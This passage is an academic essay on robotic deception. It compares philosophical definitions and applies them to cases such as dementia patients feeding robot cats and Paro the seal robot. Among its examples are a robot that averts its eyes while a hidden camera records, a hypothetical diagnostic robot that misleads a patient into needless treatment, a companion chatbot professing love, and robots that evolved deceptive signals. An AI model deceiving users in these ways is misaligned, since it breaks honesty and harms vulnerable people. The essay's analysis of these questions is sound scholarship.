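# Robotic deception defined by misleading impressions, and the problem of detecting it from how users respond

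## What it means to say that a robot deceives

Robotic deception, a topic in robot ethics, concerns robots whose speech, movements or appearance give people a false impression of the robots themselves or their surroundings. Philosophers and engineers disagree about whether such deception is always bad, and even about what counts as deception.

Most of the debate is about social robots. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, use "social robot" to mean a robot with a physical body that can interact with people socially. Examples include Paro, a fur-covered robot seal that care staff give to older people as therapy, and robotic cats that purr, meow and roll onto their backs. The definition excludes a talking face on a screen because it has no body.

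People readily treat such machines as if they were alive or had minds. This is usually called anthropomorphism, which the psychologist Nicholas Epley and colleagues explained in 2007 as imbuing nonhuman agents with "humanlike characteristics, motivations, intentions, and emotions". Researchers have used the word inconsistently. In *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction*, Axelsson and Shevlin (2026) cite a count of seven definitions across 57 studies, in which the most common practice was to give no definition. Some of those studies used the word for a robot's physical shape. Axelsson and Shevlin use it only for what users perceive, and call the human features a designer adds, such as a face or a conversational manner, anthropomimesis. Either can occur without the other. People see human qualities in machines that nobody built to look human, and a designer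 who adds many human features may produce a machine that seems fake to users.

Deception by a robot requires a misleading impression, which is an impression of the robot or its surroundings that is inaccurate and that the robot's signals have caused. Anthropomorphism alone is not deception, because someone can chat to a robot seal, much as people chat to their cars, without being wrong about anything. Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, a philosophical guide to the subject, counts speech, behaviour and physical appearance as signals, so a spoken "I'm hungry", a slight sway that looks like breathing and a coat of fur all qualify.

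*Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), a paper on social robots and informed consent, offers two useful terms. "Design congruence" is the match between a robot's outward appearance and its underlying capabilities, and "perceptual congruence" is the match between a user's understanding of the interaction and its technical reality. A misleading impression is a failure of perceptual congruence. The paper also asserts that mismatches in the design lead directly to mismatches in the user's perception, even when someone has told the user clearly what the robot is. That seems too strong, because if Axelsson and Shevlin are right that heavy-handed human features can put people off, a badly mismatched robot may fool nobody. Determining whether a robot has fooled a particular person requires evidence about that person.

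### Lying and deceiving

Philosophers distinguish lying from deceiving, though everyday speech does not, and the difference matters a good deal for robots. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying: to lie is to make a statement to another person that one believes to be false, with the intention that this person believe it to be true. The listener does not have to believe the statement. If Sophie tells Nicole that she got no homework today, and Nicole does not believe her, Sophie has still lied. The statement does not have to be false either. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner who wants to mislead his interrogators tells them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. The comrade happens to be there, so the prisoner has lied without deceiving anyone about where the man is.

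Unlike "lie", "deceive" is what philosophers call an achievement or success verb, like "win" or "find". An act counts as deceiving only if it has a particular result, which on the traditional account is that somebody has a false belief. Deceiving doesn't require a statement. A person can deceive by wearing a wedding ring while unmarried, or by packing a bag as though for a holiday in order to catch a thief. A person can also deceive with a true statement. In another of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week, and Mary answers that he has had mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she went on a date with him last night. If John concludes that she has not seen him, Mary has deceived him without lying.

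Deception usually means that someone actually ends up with a false belief, but Sharkey and Sharkey quote a 1981 definition by the psychologist Miron Zuckerman and colleagues that requires only an act "intended to foster" one. In the usual sense, a robot cat could deceive someone even though it makes no statements and so cannot lie. Whether it does may vary between users, because the same purr can give one person a false belief but not another.

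### Why the standard definition fits robots badly

The standard philosophical definition of deception also requires an intention. The philosopher Thomas Carson roughly defines deception as "intentionally causing someone to have false beliefs". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two of his more exact versions:

- *x* deceives *y* exactly when *x* intentionally brings *y* to accept a false claim *p* which *x* does not take to be true.
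- *x* deceives *y* exactly when *x* intentionally brings *y* to accept a false claim *p*, or intentionally keeps *y* from giving it up, while knowing or believing *p* to be false.

For causing a false belief with or without an intention, Carson uses the word "mislead".

If *x* is a robot and robots have no beliefs, the belief clause of the first version holds trivially, since a thing without beliefs does not believe that *p* is true, while the belief clause of the second version can never hold. But a thing without beliefs presumably has no intentions either, so the robot cannot deceive under either version, because both require it to act "intentionally". If some robots do have intentions, they can deceive in Carson's sense, but this weakens the common complaint that robots pretend to have wants and purposes when they have none. As Danaher points out, whether robots have intentions, beliefs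 and desires is one of the things people say robots deceive us about. There is no strict contradiction here, since a robot might have goals and still lack affection, but a definition that cannot be applied until this dispute is settled is of little use to anyone who has to judge a robot now.

One can instead put the designer or manufacturer in the place of *x*. This sometimes works well, but sometimes neither has a suitable intention. According to Sharkey and Sharkey, Paro's makers wanted it to remind people of a pet and relieve some of their stress, not to make anyone believe it was a real seal. So if a woman with dementia comes to think that Paro is a living animal that loves her, she has a false belief, but on Carson's definition nobody has deceived her.

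Some philosophers accept that result, while others take it as a reason to start from the person who ends up with the wrong idea. On Danaher's first-pass definition, a robot deceives whenever something in its speech, behaviour or appearance gives the people dealing with it a false or misleading idea. Definitions like this are effect-based, meaning that they count something as deception because of what it leads people to think, not because of what anyone intended. Danaher's full definition adds further conditions, including an ulterior end.

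### Three cases

The first case, which is thinly documented, is a care-home resident who tried to feed a robot cat. In a trial of affordable robot pets that Hannah Bradwell and colleagues published in 2022, a caregiver recalled that the resident enjoyed feeding the cat and mentioned that she was on a puréed diet, which suggests that she used real food. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia*, a review of 26 studies by Wang, Perugia and colleagues (2025), retells the episode alongside a study of people with dementia living at home, who often asked about feeding their robot cat or letting it out. The cat cannot feel hunger. Danaher uses the term "superficial state deception" for cases where a robot signals a capacity or inner state that it lacks, although he doubts that most of them should be called deception at all.

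In the second case, a robot turns its eyes away from someone while a concealed camera keeps recording her. Danaher takes the example from *Averting Robot Eyes* (2017), a law-review essay on the privacy harms of home robots in which Kaminski, Rueben and colleagues call on designers to practice "honest anthropomorphism". Between humans, averted eyes are a fairly good sign that someone is not looking. The robot's averted eyes hide a capacity that it has and is using, so this is hidden state deception.

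Danaher invented the third case, in which a diagnostic robot gives a patient a misleading impression of her health to tempt her into treatment she does not need. This is external state deception, because the signal is about something outside the robot. Danaher thinks it is important in practice but philosophically unremarkable, since the rules that apply to a human who did the same should also apply to the robot.

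An onlooker could most easily detect a successful deception in the patient's case, because she can say what she now believes about her health and a second doctor can check whether it is true. With the averted eyes, there may be nothing to see, since a person whom the robot has fooled carries on with her evening just as she would if she knew about the camera and did not mind it. The resident with the cat responds in a striking way, but her behavior is hard to interpret. She may believe that the cat is alive and hungry. She may know that it is a machine and enjoy the ritual anyway, as an audience goes along with a play, which is commonly called suspension of disbelief. Or she may have no settled view of what the cat is when she lifts the spoon.

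### The missing method

Wang and colleagues reviewed the dementia studies to ask, among other questions, which perceptions and responses might indicate that deception is taking place. In the first version of the review, they wrote that philosophers describe robotic deception by its effects, but research has not shown how to identify those effects systematically from users' perceptions and responses. They think this is partly because the definitions came from philosophical argument and have stayed largely disconnected from empirical work on how people respond to robots.

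Under an effect-based definition, to establish that a robot has deceived someone, one must show what is true of the robot or the relevant part of the world, that the person believes otherwise, and that the robot's signals led to that belief. An engineer can often establish the first by inspecting the robot, at least when the dispute is about cameras rather than feelings. Inspecting the robot cannot establish the other two, because they concern the user.

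Whether Sophie lied depends on what she believed and intended, not on what Nicole thought. Carson's definition of deception involves both parties, but an investigator who finds no intention to deceive can still rule out deception without learning what the alleged victim thought. An effect-based definition doesn't allow this. Its main attraction is that nobody has to determine what a robot intends, but the verdict then depends almost entirely on what users think. Without a method for finding that out, the definition may be correct and still leave every disputed case undecided.

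Asking what a robot's signals tend to make people think, rather than what a particular person thinks, only partly avoids the problem. It would help with the resident who can no longer explain herself, since nobody would need to work out what she in particular thinks. But somebody would still have to establish what people tend to think from what a number of them say and do, and feeding the cat remains ambiguous even when twenty residents do it.

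Sharkey and Sharkey quote a principle of robotics from the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public research funder, which says that robots "should not be designed in a deceptive way to exploit vulnerable users". A care home that used the effect-based definition of "deceptive" could not currently tell whether its robot cats comply. If it assumed that everyone who feeds the cat is deceived, it might take a comfort away from people who know they are holding a robot. Assuming that nobody is deceived would mean overlooking people like those in the home study who heard the meowing as a request and became distressed when they could not meet it.

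Wang and colleagues also raise the possibility that the robot may work as therapy because people overestimate it. If so, correcting the impression would remove the benefit. To test this, researchers would first need a way to tell people who have the misleading impression from people who do not, so that they could compare the two groups.

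## Definitions based on the impression a robot gives

A researcher's definition of deception determines what they need to find out about the care-home resident and her robot cat. Under one definition, she has been deceived if she tried to feed the cat. Others require her to believe that it is a real animal, or that it feels something. Under still others, only the cat's design matters.

### Definitions that look at the user

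Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In the hands of machines*, a paper on robots in aged care, call the use of robots as companions "akin to deception" but never formally define deception. They argue that a robot cannot care about anyone, so if an older person feels loved by one and is happier as a result, that is usually because she mistakenly believes the robot has properties it lacks. She may hold this belief consciously, like people who insist that a robot is pleased to see them, but Sparrow and Sparrow also include unconscious or "preconscious" reactions to how it behaves. In a footnote they accept that a robot might simply amuse people who know exactly what it is, but they doubt that this would do anyone lasting good and compare it to having an interesting view from the window.

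If they are right, lasting comfort is evidence of deception, because someone who saw the robot for what it is would soon have tired of it. Deception would then be fairly easy to detect. But they reach this conclusion by argument, without comparing people who are mistaken about a robot with people who are not. A person may be able to take lasting comfort in something she knows is a machine, just as many adults keep a teddy bear.

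Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2015), in *Developing Automated Deceptions and the Impact on Trust*, take the standpoint of a software developer who has to decide when a deceptive design is permissible. Their definition, as Sharkey and Sharkey quote it, counts a machine as deceptive if its behaviour leads someone "to believe or behave as if the machine is human", or as if it were another "carbon-based life form". Under this definition, the person's behaviour is enough, whatever they believe. A visitor who strokes Paro and asks it how it slept is behaving as if it were an animal, so on a literal reading Paro has deceived her, even if she knows it is a robot. Grodzinsky and colleagues may not have meant to include her, since their main interest was in developers who deceive users intentionally and successfully. Wang and colleagues' summary of the definition mentions only how people interpret the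 robot and omits how they behave, which an observer could check more easily.

Sorell and Draper (2017) set a much stricter test in *Second thoughts about privacy, safety and deception*, a critique of the UK research council's principles of robotics. According to Sharkey and Sharkey, they find deception only where a robot's design misleads people into believing it is a real human or animal, and only where someone intended this. Sorell and Draper conclude that Paro is not deceptive, because it can comfort people without anyone intending them to take it for a real seal. Sharkey and Sharkey point out that people rarely make this mistake except in quite limited conditions, such as when they see the robot very briefly. This is probably true of most adults, but the mistake is more common in dementia care. Two of the studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed describe people who at times took a robot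 for a real animal, especially when it moved, purred or seemed to breathe.

Sharkey and Sharkey's own definition is less demanding. On their view, a robot deceives if its appearance and programmed behaviour create an illusion, for example that it is sentient or caring, or that it understands or loves the user. Someone who knows that Paro is a machine can still be under such an illusion if she thinks it is fond of her. In 2011 they had used "deception" for designers' "efforts to develop features that promote the illusion of mental life", whereas their later definition depends on whether someone has the illusion. Sætra (2021), in *Social robot deception and the culture of trust*, also argues that robot deception is best understood through its effects on the recipient, but gives more weight to long-term effects, such as damage to the trust on which human cooperation depends.

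### Definitions that look at the design

Other writers define deception by how a robot is built, which avoids the need to study its users. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, in a 2009 book on machine morality, wrote that techniques which let a robot detect people's basic social gestures and respond with humanlike cues "are arguably forms of deception". This would cover a reception robot that nods back when someone waves, regardless of how that person interprets the nod. Andreas Matthias suggested in 2015 that a robot is involved in "a kind of deception" if it appears to have mental or emotional capabilities that it lacks. Wang and colleagues class this as a definition from the design perspective, although a robot can only appear to have feelings to someone, and Matthias's wording does not specify who that is.

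*Knowledge Isn't Power* gives the broadest definition, calling social robots "fundamentally deceptive". One of its examples is a robot that holds a user's gaze so that she feels it is paying attention, when it is only tracking a face. The paper uses "deception" to mean the lifelike presentation itself, whether or not it leads users to wrong assumptions.

Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, replace the yes-or-no question with four levels, which depend on what a system claims about itself through its words, looks or behaviour:

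- **Level 0:** The system claims nothing humanlike. Examples are an ordinary robot vacuum cleaner and a delivery robot that does not speak.
- **Level 1:** The system has humanlike features but is open about being a machine, for instance by saying "I am just a robot".
- **Level 2:** The system also suggests that it has agency, meaning goals and some independence, and does not correct users who believe this. An exercise coach that says "I believe in you!" is at this level.
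- **Level 3:** The system claims selfhood, which includes emotions, wishes and a lasting identity. Babel and colleagues put the companion chatbot Replika here, because it tells users that it loves and misses them.

A system's level does not depend on what users attribute to it. A robot vacuum stays at Level 0 even if its owner names it and says goodnight to it every evening. If a programmer makes it say "I love to vacuum!", it moves to Level 3. If it adds that it is a robot and can't really love things, it drops to Level 1. The correction lowers the level even if the listener forgets it a minute later, which matters a great deal in dementia care.

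Babel and colleagues apply the levels to robots from earlier experiments. One cleaning robot asked people to leave the kitchen so that it could vacuum quickly and then "party with you afterwards". They put this at Level 3 because it implies a relationship and a self that persists, though it is hard to imagine anyone believing it. In another experiment, a small humanoid robot, NAO, tried to influence people's guesses about how many jelly beans were in a jar. Its claim that it would be happy if people used its guess came close to Level 3. Its report of what "my computer vision system" had counted was harder to classify, because "my" suggests agency while "computer vision system" reminds the listener that the speaker is a machine.

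So assigning the levels requires judgement, though it requires no data about users. Babel and colleagues also define deception as "a deliberate act" but include designs that mislead unintentionally, without reconciling the two. Their approach, like design definitions generally, is practical because an inspector can apply it before anyone has met the robot. But the inspector can't use it to tell whether the robot fools anyone. For anyone concerned with what happens to users, a high level is at most a reason to investigate how they respond.

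### Danaher's two definitions

Danaher's first-pass definition requires a signal from the robot that creates "a misleading or false impression among those who interact with the robot". A few pages later he calls this too simple and builds a second definition on work by the philosophers Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell.

According to Isaac and Bridewell, a speaker deceives by breaking the standing norms of a conversation for an ulterior end. Standing norms are the expectations people share about what the conversation is for and how to conduct it. They usually favour the truth, and the philosopher Paul Grice described them as maxims of being informative, relevant and clear, among others. But the norms vary with the occasion. If a friend asks what you thought of her poem, the norms of friendship permit you to dodge the question by replying that she must have put a lot of work into it.

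This covers only speech, and Danaher extends it to gestures and appearance. His considered definition has three conditions:

- The robot uses a signal, such as a statement or a humanlike cue.
- The way it uses the signal violates the expectations or norms that people usually associate with such signals, most commonly because it is objectively false or misleading.
- This serves an ulterior end that belongs either to the robot or to a third party.

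The ulterior end need not be sinister, and the robot need not have a mind. Danaher notes that even a simple algorithm "aims" to produce some output, and he expects that the end will often belong to the designer or manufacturer. He recommends asking whose motives a robot's signals serve, which he calls the Cyrano de Bergerac question. In Edmond Rostand's play, Cyrano writes love letters for a handsomer man, and Roxane falls in love without knowing that the feelings in them are Cyrano's. Other philosophers deny that deception requires an ulterior end.

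None of the three conditions mentions an impression. Danaher may assume that somebody is misled, but as he words the definition, a robot that sends a false signal for an ulterior end deceives even if its user immediately recognizes the signal as false. The definition also requires different evidence, because an investigator would have to establish what people normally expect of such a signal and whose purpose the breach serves, but not what this particular user thinks.

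Two of Danaher's three types of deception concern the robot itself: superficial state deception, where it signals a capacity it lacks, and hidden state deception, where it conceals one it has. Either can occur without the other, though critics often treat them as a single problem called dishonest anthropomorphism. A robot with working eyes might look away while a separate camera records, concealing its ability to record without signaling any capacity it lacks. If a robot's eyes follow people around but can't see, it signals a capacity it lacks but need not conceal one.

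Danaher considers hidden state deception the most serious kind, and a form of betrayal when the robot has become someone's companion. He argues that superficial state deception is usually not deception, because consistent outward behaviour is the best evidence anyone has of another's inner states. A purr therefore does not break the norm for purring merely because a machine produced it. A robot would break such a norm if it behaved inconsistently, for example by professing affection and at other times acting against its user's interests. If a companion robot shows some affection but does not do everything a loving friend would, Danaher considers its affection limited rather than false, and the norm is not broken.

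He accepts that people can still get the wrong idea. Eyes painted on a robot might make someone think that it can see, and his remedy is to check whether its gaze follows her around the room or whether it can describe what she is wearing. So a robot can mislead someone without deceiving her under the considered definition, but not under the first-pass one.

According to AIhub's *Will humans accept robots that can lie* (2024), researchers asked almost 500 people about three scenarios involving deceptive robots. The participants accepted a lie about the outside world that spared someone pain, but not a lie about the robot's own capabilities. They usually blamed developers or other third parties for the lies they found unacceptable, which fits Danaher's view that the ulterior end often belongs to someone other than the robot. The survey is little help in deciding whether purring is deceptive,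 because the researchers had already classed the scenarios as deception.

### The definition used in dementia research

Wang and colleagues say they "primarily adopt" Danaher's definition for their review of robots in dementia care. But they quote, in slightly altered wording, the first-pass definition, which leaves out the breach of norms and the ulterior end. This omission greatly affects which of their cases count as deception.

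In one study, a woman with severe dementia repeatedly touched the crotch of Hiro, a baby-like robot, and tried to undress it when it began to cry. A member of staff suggested that she was checking its diaper. If so, the crying gave her a false impression, and Hiro deceived her on the first-pass definition. On Danaher's considered definition it probably did not, because a cry does not violate the norms for crying just because it comes from a robot. Other cases fit the considered definition even less well. One person with dementia felt the hard body of a robot cat and concluded that it "must be injured". Another described a robot dog that was not responding as "dead, poor old sod". A robot's appearance can count as a signal, so these are misleading impressions too (unless the second remark was a joke). But nobody made the cat hard to suggest an injury, and it is difficult to name a norm that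 an unresponsive robot dog violates.

Some cases would still count as deception. In a study of Telenoid, a humanoid robot through which a person in another room speaks, the speakers often used a voice changer to sound more like a child. People normally expect a voice to reflect who is speaking, and the speakers had a purpose in altering theirs. If the listeners did not know about the voice changer, this looks like deception on either definition.

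The robot cat is harder to classify than Danaher's discussion suggests. A hungry cat eats when offered food, but a robot cat that meows as if hungry does not. Its behaviour is deceptive if this makes it inconsistent but not if it is merely incomplete, and Danaher gives no rule for deciding which it is. The same problem arises for Ryan, a talking robot in the review, which told people that it felt hungry. Still, Danaher says that such signals are usually not deceptive, so a reader cannot take the cases in the review as examples of deception in his considered sense.

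### The definitions applied to three cases

Most of these writers give only a sufficient condition for deception. If a case doesn't meet it, the result is no verdict, because the robot may still be deceptive. Sorell and Draper's "only if" states a necessary condition, so a case that doesn't meet it gets a "no". The table takes each definition literally. The definitions from Wallach and Allen, Matthias, and Sorell and Draper are given as Sharkey and Sharkey report them.

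| Definition | A resident tries to feed a robot cat | A robot averts its eyes and keeps recording | A robot misleads a patient about her health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow and Sparrow | Yes, if her pleasure depends on a mistaken belief about the cat | No verdict | No verdict |
| Grodzinsky and colleagues | Yes, because she behaves as if it were alive | Arguably yes, if she treats its gaze like a person's | No verdict |
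| Sorell and Draper | Only if she believes it is a real cat and someone intended this | No | No |
| Sharkey and Sharkey | Yes, if she thinks it feels hunger | Probably yes, if she thinks it is not watching | Probably yes, if she believes it |
| Wallach and Allen | Unclear, because its cues are catlike | Arguably yes, because of the eyes | No verdict |
| Matthias | Yes, if it appears to feel hunger | No verdict | No verdict |
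| Babel and colleagues | Level 0 or Level 3 | Level 1 or higher, because of the eyes | Depends on how it talks |
| Danaher, first pass | Yes, if its signals make her think it is hungry | Yes, if she thinks it is not watching | Yes, if she believes it |
| Danaher, considered | Usually no | Yes | Yes, even if she does not believe it |

Better evidence about the resident would settle some of the disagreements over the cat. If she believes that it is a real, hungry animal, the four definitions in the table that depend only on her state of mind or behaviour all count the cat as deceptive. Sorell and Draper's definition also requires that someone meant her to believe it, and Danaher's considered definition would usually still not count the cat as deceptive. If she knows that it is a machine and enjoys the ritual, most of the definitions that counted it as deceptive no longer do. Grodzinsky and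 colleagues' definition still does because of what she does with the spoon, and Matthias's may because of how the cat seems. More evidence about her would not settle these remaining disagreements, because they are about what the word "deception" should cover.

Babel and colleagues wrote their framework with humanlike machines in mind, so the cat could fall at either of two levels. They say that even a speechless system claims humanlikeness if it communicates goals or emotions, and they treat claims to emotion as claims to selfhood. The cat therefore belongs at Level 3 with the chatbot that professes love if its purring communicates contentment, and at Level 0 with the vacuum cleaner if it doesn't.

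The averted eyes make the robot seem less capable than it is. Several of the definitions don't cover this case because they deal only with robots that seem more capable than they are. Under Sorell and Draper's test, the robot is not deceptive, because the woman knows what it is. Wallach and Allen's definition and the Babel framework apply to the humanlike eyes, and would give the same result for an identical robot with no camera. The result depends on the recording only under Danaher's definitions and probably Sharkey and Sharkey's. Under Danaher's first-pass definition, an investigator must also show that the woman took the averted eyes to mean that nothing was watching her. But Danaher himself calls the practice "undeniably deceptive" because it breaks the norm for averted eyes, without asking what any particular user thought.

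Four of the nine definitions don't cover the misled patient, which should be the easiest case, because they concern the nature of the robot and her false impression is about her own body. Taken literally, Sorell and Draper's test would not even count a robot as deceptive if it talked her into a needless operation. They surely did not intend this result, which comes from using a test for companion robots as a general definition. If the patient is suspicious and sees a second doctor, the robot meets only one of Danaher's two definitions, because it has broken a norm for an ulterior end without creating the intended impression.

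### What "misleading impression" leaves open

Danaher's first-pass definition is the broadest of these that still depends on users, which helps to explain why empirical researchers would choose it. Its central phrase is vague in several ways, and a researcher would have to settle each of them before collecting data.

The definition refers to an impression that a signal "creates", so a robot cannot count as deceptive until someone has encountered it. A manufacturer, or a care home choosing between two products, would want to know sooner. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deceptive behaviour in AI systems, defines deception as the "systematic production of false beliefs in others" in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. This definition covers regular patterns of behaviour that tend to create false beliefs, so nobody has to prove that a given user has one. It might exclude a single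 misdiagnosis, which is not a regular pattern. It also leaves open how strong the tendency must be, such as whether a purring robot cat deceives if it convinces one resident in thirty that it is alive. Sharkey and Sharkey classify something as deception if it creates an actual illusion, but judge whether it is wrong by its likely impact on individuals and society.

Findings of deception also depend on whose impressions count. People who know some robotics can enjoy a robot's performance as they would a magic show, looking for how the trick works. Sharkey and Sharkey think this is less likely with very young children or older people with cognitive limitations. A researcher may therefore find no deception when testing a robot cat on engineering students, but a good deal when testing it in a dementia ward. Danaher's phrase "those who interact with the robot" includes both groups but leaves out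 people who only hear about the robot. Sharkey and Sharkey worry that friends and relatives may come to think a robot pet is meeting an older person's social needs, and visit her less. Their mistake could harm her more than any mistake of her own. Under Danaher's wording, whether the robot has deceived them seems, oddly, to depend on whether they have interacted with it.

An "impression" might be a belief or something more like a reflex. Sparrow and Sparrow include preconscious reactions among the delusions that make people feel loved. The philosophers Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel, whose view Danaher reports, argue that humanlike cues trigger emotional reactions immediately, without any false belief, so relying on such cues is not in itself deceptive. Both pairs could watch the same person soften when a robot looks up at her and disagree about whether it had misled her, and her behaviour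 alone would not settle the question. Wang and colleagues retell the case of a person with dementia who called Paro a friendly little seal and declared love for it, and then remarked, "I am scratching his tummy. There are his batteries." The person treated Paro like a pet while apparently knowing that it was a machine.

Wang and colleagues argue that no existing definition captures people who suspend disbelief without being aware of it, and offer their own account based on fast and slow thinking. This seems too harsh on the definition they adopted as a first pass. That definition does not mention awareness, so it already covers someone who unknowingly takes a robot for a living thing. However, it does not distinguish that person from someone who is playing along.

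A signal can also mislead without being false. Isaac and Bridewell give the example of paltering, in which a speaker distracts someone with an irrelevant truth. The robot with the hidden camera does something similar, since its eyes really are pointing away from the woman, but she draws a false conclusion from this. Danaher's first-pass definition depends only on the resulting impression, so a true signal can deceive just as a false one can. His considered definition also allows for true but deceptive signals, provided that they break a norm. If the polite reply about the poem leaves the poet thinking that her friend liked it, the friend has given her a false impression but has broken no norm. A robot that gave the same reply would therefore deceive her on the first definition but not on the second.

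Sometimes a true but misleading statement comes from a person rather than the robot. In a hospital study that Wang and colleagues reviewed, a staff member introduced Paro to a patient as a social robot with sensors in its whiskers, and added, "If you talk to it, it responds to you." This is accurate, but a patient could still conclude that Paro understands what he says. An investigator would then have to work out how much of that impression came from the robot and how much from the introduction.

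## Whether deception requires an intention or a purpose

Neither Paro's makers nor the member of staff who introduced it need have wanted the patient to think that the robot understood him. If he thought so anyway, Sharkey and Sharkey would call it deception. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- People can acquire a false belief that nobody meant to give them.
- Where this happens among animals, and sometimes among humans, we already call it deception.
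- The look and programmed behaviour of some robots give people illusions that nobody need have intended, for example that the robot cares about them.
- So some robots deceive people, whether or not anyone intends it.

Even Carson accepts that people can acquire false beliefs by accident, though he would say they had been misled, not deceived. The disagreement is therefore about whether "deception" is the right word for unintended cases.

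Biologists describe the viceroy butterfly as deceptive, although a butterfly has no intentions about what birds believe. The viceroy is good to eat, but it has the markings of the monarch, which birds recognize as inedible. Other examples from biology include the distraction displays that some birds and fish use to draw attention away from their young, and the feigned death of various lizards, rodents and sharks. A human example is doll therapy, which uses ordinary baby dolls manufactured as toys for children. Carers give the dolls to people with dementia to stir memories and start conversations. Ian James and colleagues reported in 2006 that many of these people came to believe that the doll was a real baby. They tried to feed it, and some would give up their own bed so that it could sleep well.

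The animal examples support a weaker conclusion than the one Sharkey and Sharkey draw. They are a reason to replace the requirement of intention with one of benefit, but not to drop both. Sharkey and Sharkey take their definition of animal deception from Bond and Robinson (1988), who called it "a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator". Under that definition, a butterfly's markings would not count as deception if they confused birds without helping the butterfly.

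The dolls are a better example, since a doll gains nothing from anyone's mistake. But a follower of Carson can reply that the dolls mislead without deceiving, and no observation of residents feeding them could prove this wrong. The dolls are also a doubtful example of deception without intention. The toymaker did not intend to deceive anyone, but a carer who hands over a doll expecting the resident to take it for a baby may well intend to.

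Sharkey and Sharkey also appeal to the philosopher Sissela Bok, who defined a lie as "any intentionally deceptive message which is stated". On Bok's view, someone who passes on false information in good faith, perhaps because they are misinformed, tired, inarticulate or even delusional, has not lied, though the listener may still be deceived. A 1982 critical notice of Bok's *Lying* objects that the definition does not work for anyone who thinks that true statements can be deceptive. But Bok's usage still supports Sharkey and Sharkey, because the word "intentionally" would be redundant if all deception were intentional. However, her cases all involve sincere speakers, and a purring robot is neither sincere nor insincere. The nearest parallel is a person who talks about a robot. Sharkey and Sharkey mention marketing that credited a toy robot, Cozmo, with "real emotions". A copywriter who believed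 this would, in Bok's terms, have deceived customers without lying to them.

### The case for requiring an intention

Sorell and Draper hold that deception requires an intention, and they complain that Sharkey and Sharkey's earlier work set the threshold for deception too low. Their main example is Paro, a robot that cries out like a baby harp seal and responds to stroking or hitting, as Sharkey and Wood describe in *The Paro seal robot*. Sorell and Draper argue that someone who offers Paro for comfort doesn't need to make anyone believe it is a real seal.

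This shows that people can use Paro without deceiving anyone, but not that everyone does. According to Quartz's *Robots could save the world from its aging problem*, health care providers say that they introduce Paro factually, but more clearly to some people than to others. Some explain that it is a robot, while others just say "this is Paro". A therapist might choose the shorter introduction to save time, or because the patient will think the robot is an animal and be calmer as a result. In the second case, the intention that Sorell and Draper require is the therapist's, not the designer's or the manufacturer's. A researcher who applied their definition would have to interview the therapist as well as the patient.

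Sorell and Draper think that deception in robotics is wrong only when the deceiver wants to manipulate someone for selfish ends. Sharkey and Sharkey judge deception by its likely effects. They regard some deceptions as harmless fun and cite evidence that robot pets can improve people's health. Both pairs could therefore approve of the same use of Paro while disagreeing about whether to call it deceptive.

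### When a mistake is only a mistake

The main objection to defining deception by its effects alone is that every misreading of a machine then counts as deception. Suppose a robot cat's eyes glow red when its battery is low, and its owner concludes that the cat is angry with her. The cat has deceived her on Sharkey and Sharkey's definition, because its programmed behaviour has given her the illusion that it has an emotion, but it seems more natural to say that she misunderstood a battery light.

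The distinction affects which response is appropriate. In *Reasoning About Deceit*, Bridewell and Isaac point out that an outright lie may call for a formal challenge, whereas a false belief may call only for education. Isaac and Bridewell (2013) had already argued, in a paper on detecting deception in dialogue, that the right response to an utterance depends on which kind it is. The maker of the red-eyed cat should probably explain the light or change its colour. If the company had chosen red to frighten owners into buying a new battery, a better manual would hardly be enough.

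Sharkey and Sharkey could accept that the cat deceives its owner, because they judge deceptions by the harm they do, and this one does very little. But then calling a robot deceptive is no longer a criticism, which it was meant to be in the UK research council's principle against deceptive design. Anyone who wants to keep the critical sense without requiring an intention needs another way to separate deception from error.

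### An ulterior end

On Isaac and Bridewell's 2017 account, a misleading impression is deceptive only if it serves an ulterior end, meaning one that the speaker gives priority over the norms of the conversation. Where there is no such end, Bridewell and Isaac expect clarification or education to resolve the apparent disagreement. A battery light that its owner misreads is an example, because reading the manual corrects the mistake.

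Requiring a purpose is less demanding than requiring an intention to cause a false belief. Isaac and Bridewell count both bullshitting (reckless disregard for the truth) and pandering (bullshitting to flatter a particular audience) as deception. Neither requires the speaker to believe that what they say is false. A programmer who makes a companion robot tell every user that it missed them may have no opinion about whether robots can miss people. The greeting can still count as deception if its purpose is to keep customers attached to the product.

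It is hard to establish whose purpose a robot's signal serves. Danaher notes that concealed recording might serve a company that wants marketing data, a government that hopes to identify terrorists or, if the robot is sophisticated enough, the robot itself. In each case, the person being recorded sees the robot avert its eyes in the same way. A study of users therefore could not answer Danaher's Cyrano question, and a researcher would need design documents, data-sharing contracts or candid engineers.

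This test is hard to apply to Paro. Its makers wanted to relieve stress, an end other than truth, but it is unclear whether a misleading impression serves that end. If a patient would relax just as much knowing that she was holding a machine, any illusion is a by-product. If she relaxes only because she thinks the seal is fond of her, the illusion serves the makers' end and Paro is something like a white lie. Judging the makers' purpose therefore depends partly on a question that Wang and colleagues raised, whether the therapy works because people overestimate the robot.

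### A benefit to the sender

Biologists cannot ask a butterfly about its purposes, so they judge whether it is deceptive by whether it benefits. This is called functional deception, and evolution can produce it without any intention. Wagner and Arkin (2011), in *Acting Deceptively*, adopt Bond and Robinson's definition for robots because it covers unconscious and unintentional deception. They focus on the deceiver and argue that a robot needs specific knowledge of the individual it is trying to fool.

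Functional deception can arise in machines without anyone programming it directly. In an experiment that Dario Floreano and colleagues published in 2007, robots evolved the ability to send deceptive signals to other robots. Sharkey and Sharkey reply that humans still designed the evolutionary process and its objective. That is a good reason to hold the humans responsible, but it does not show that anyone intended the deceptive signals.

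The philosopher Brian Skyrms gave functional deception a mathematical form in 2010, using a type of game devised by David Lewis. A sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal. A receiver, who cannot observe the state, receives the signal and chooses an action. The state and the action together determine what each of them gains. As Fallis and Lewis (2019), in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, summarize Skyrms's view, a sender deceives a receiver when three conditions hold:

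- The sender sends the receiver a signal.
- The signal misleads the receiver.
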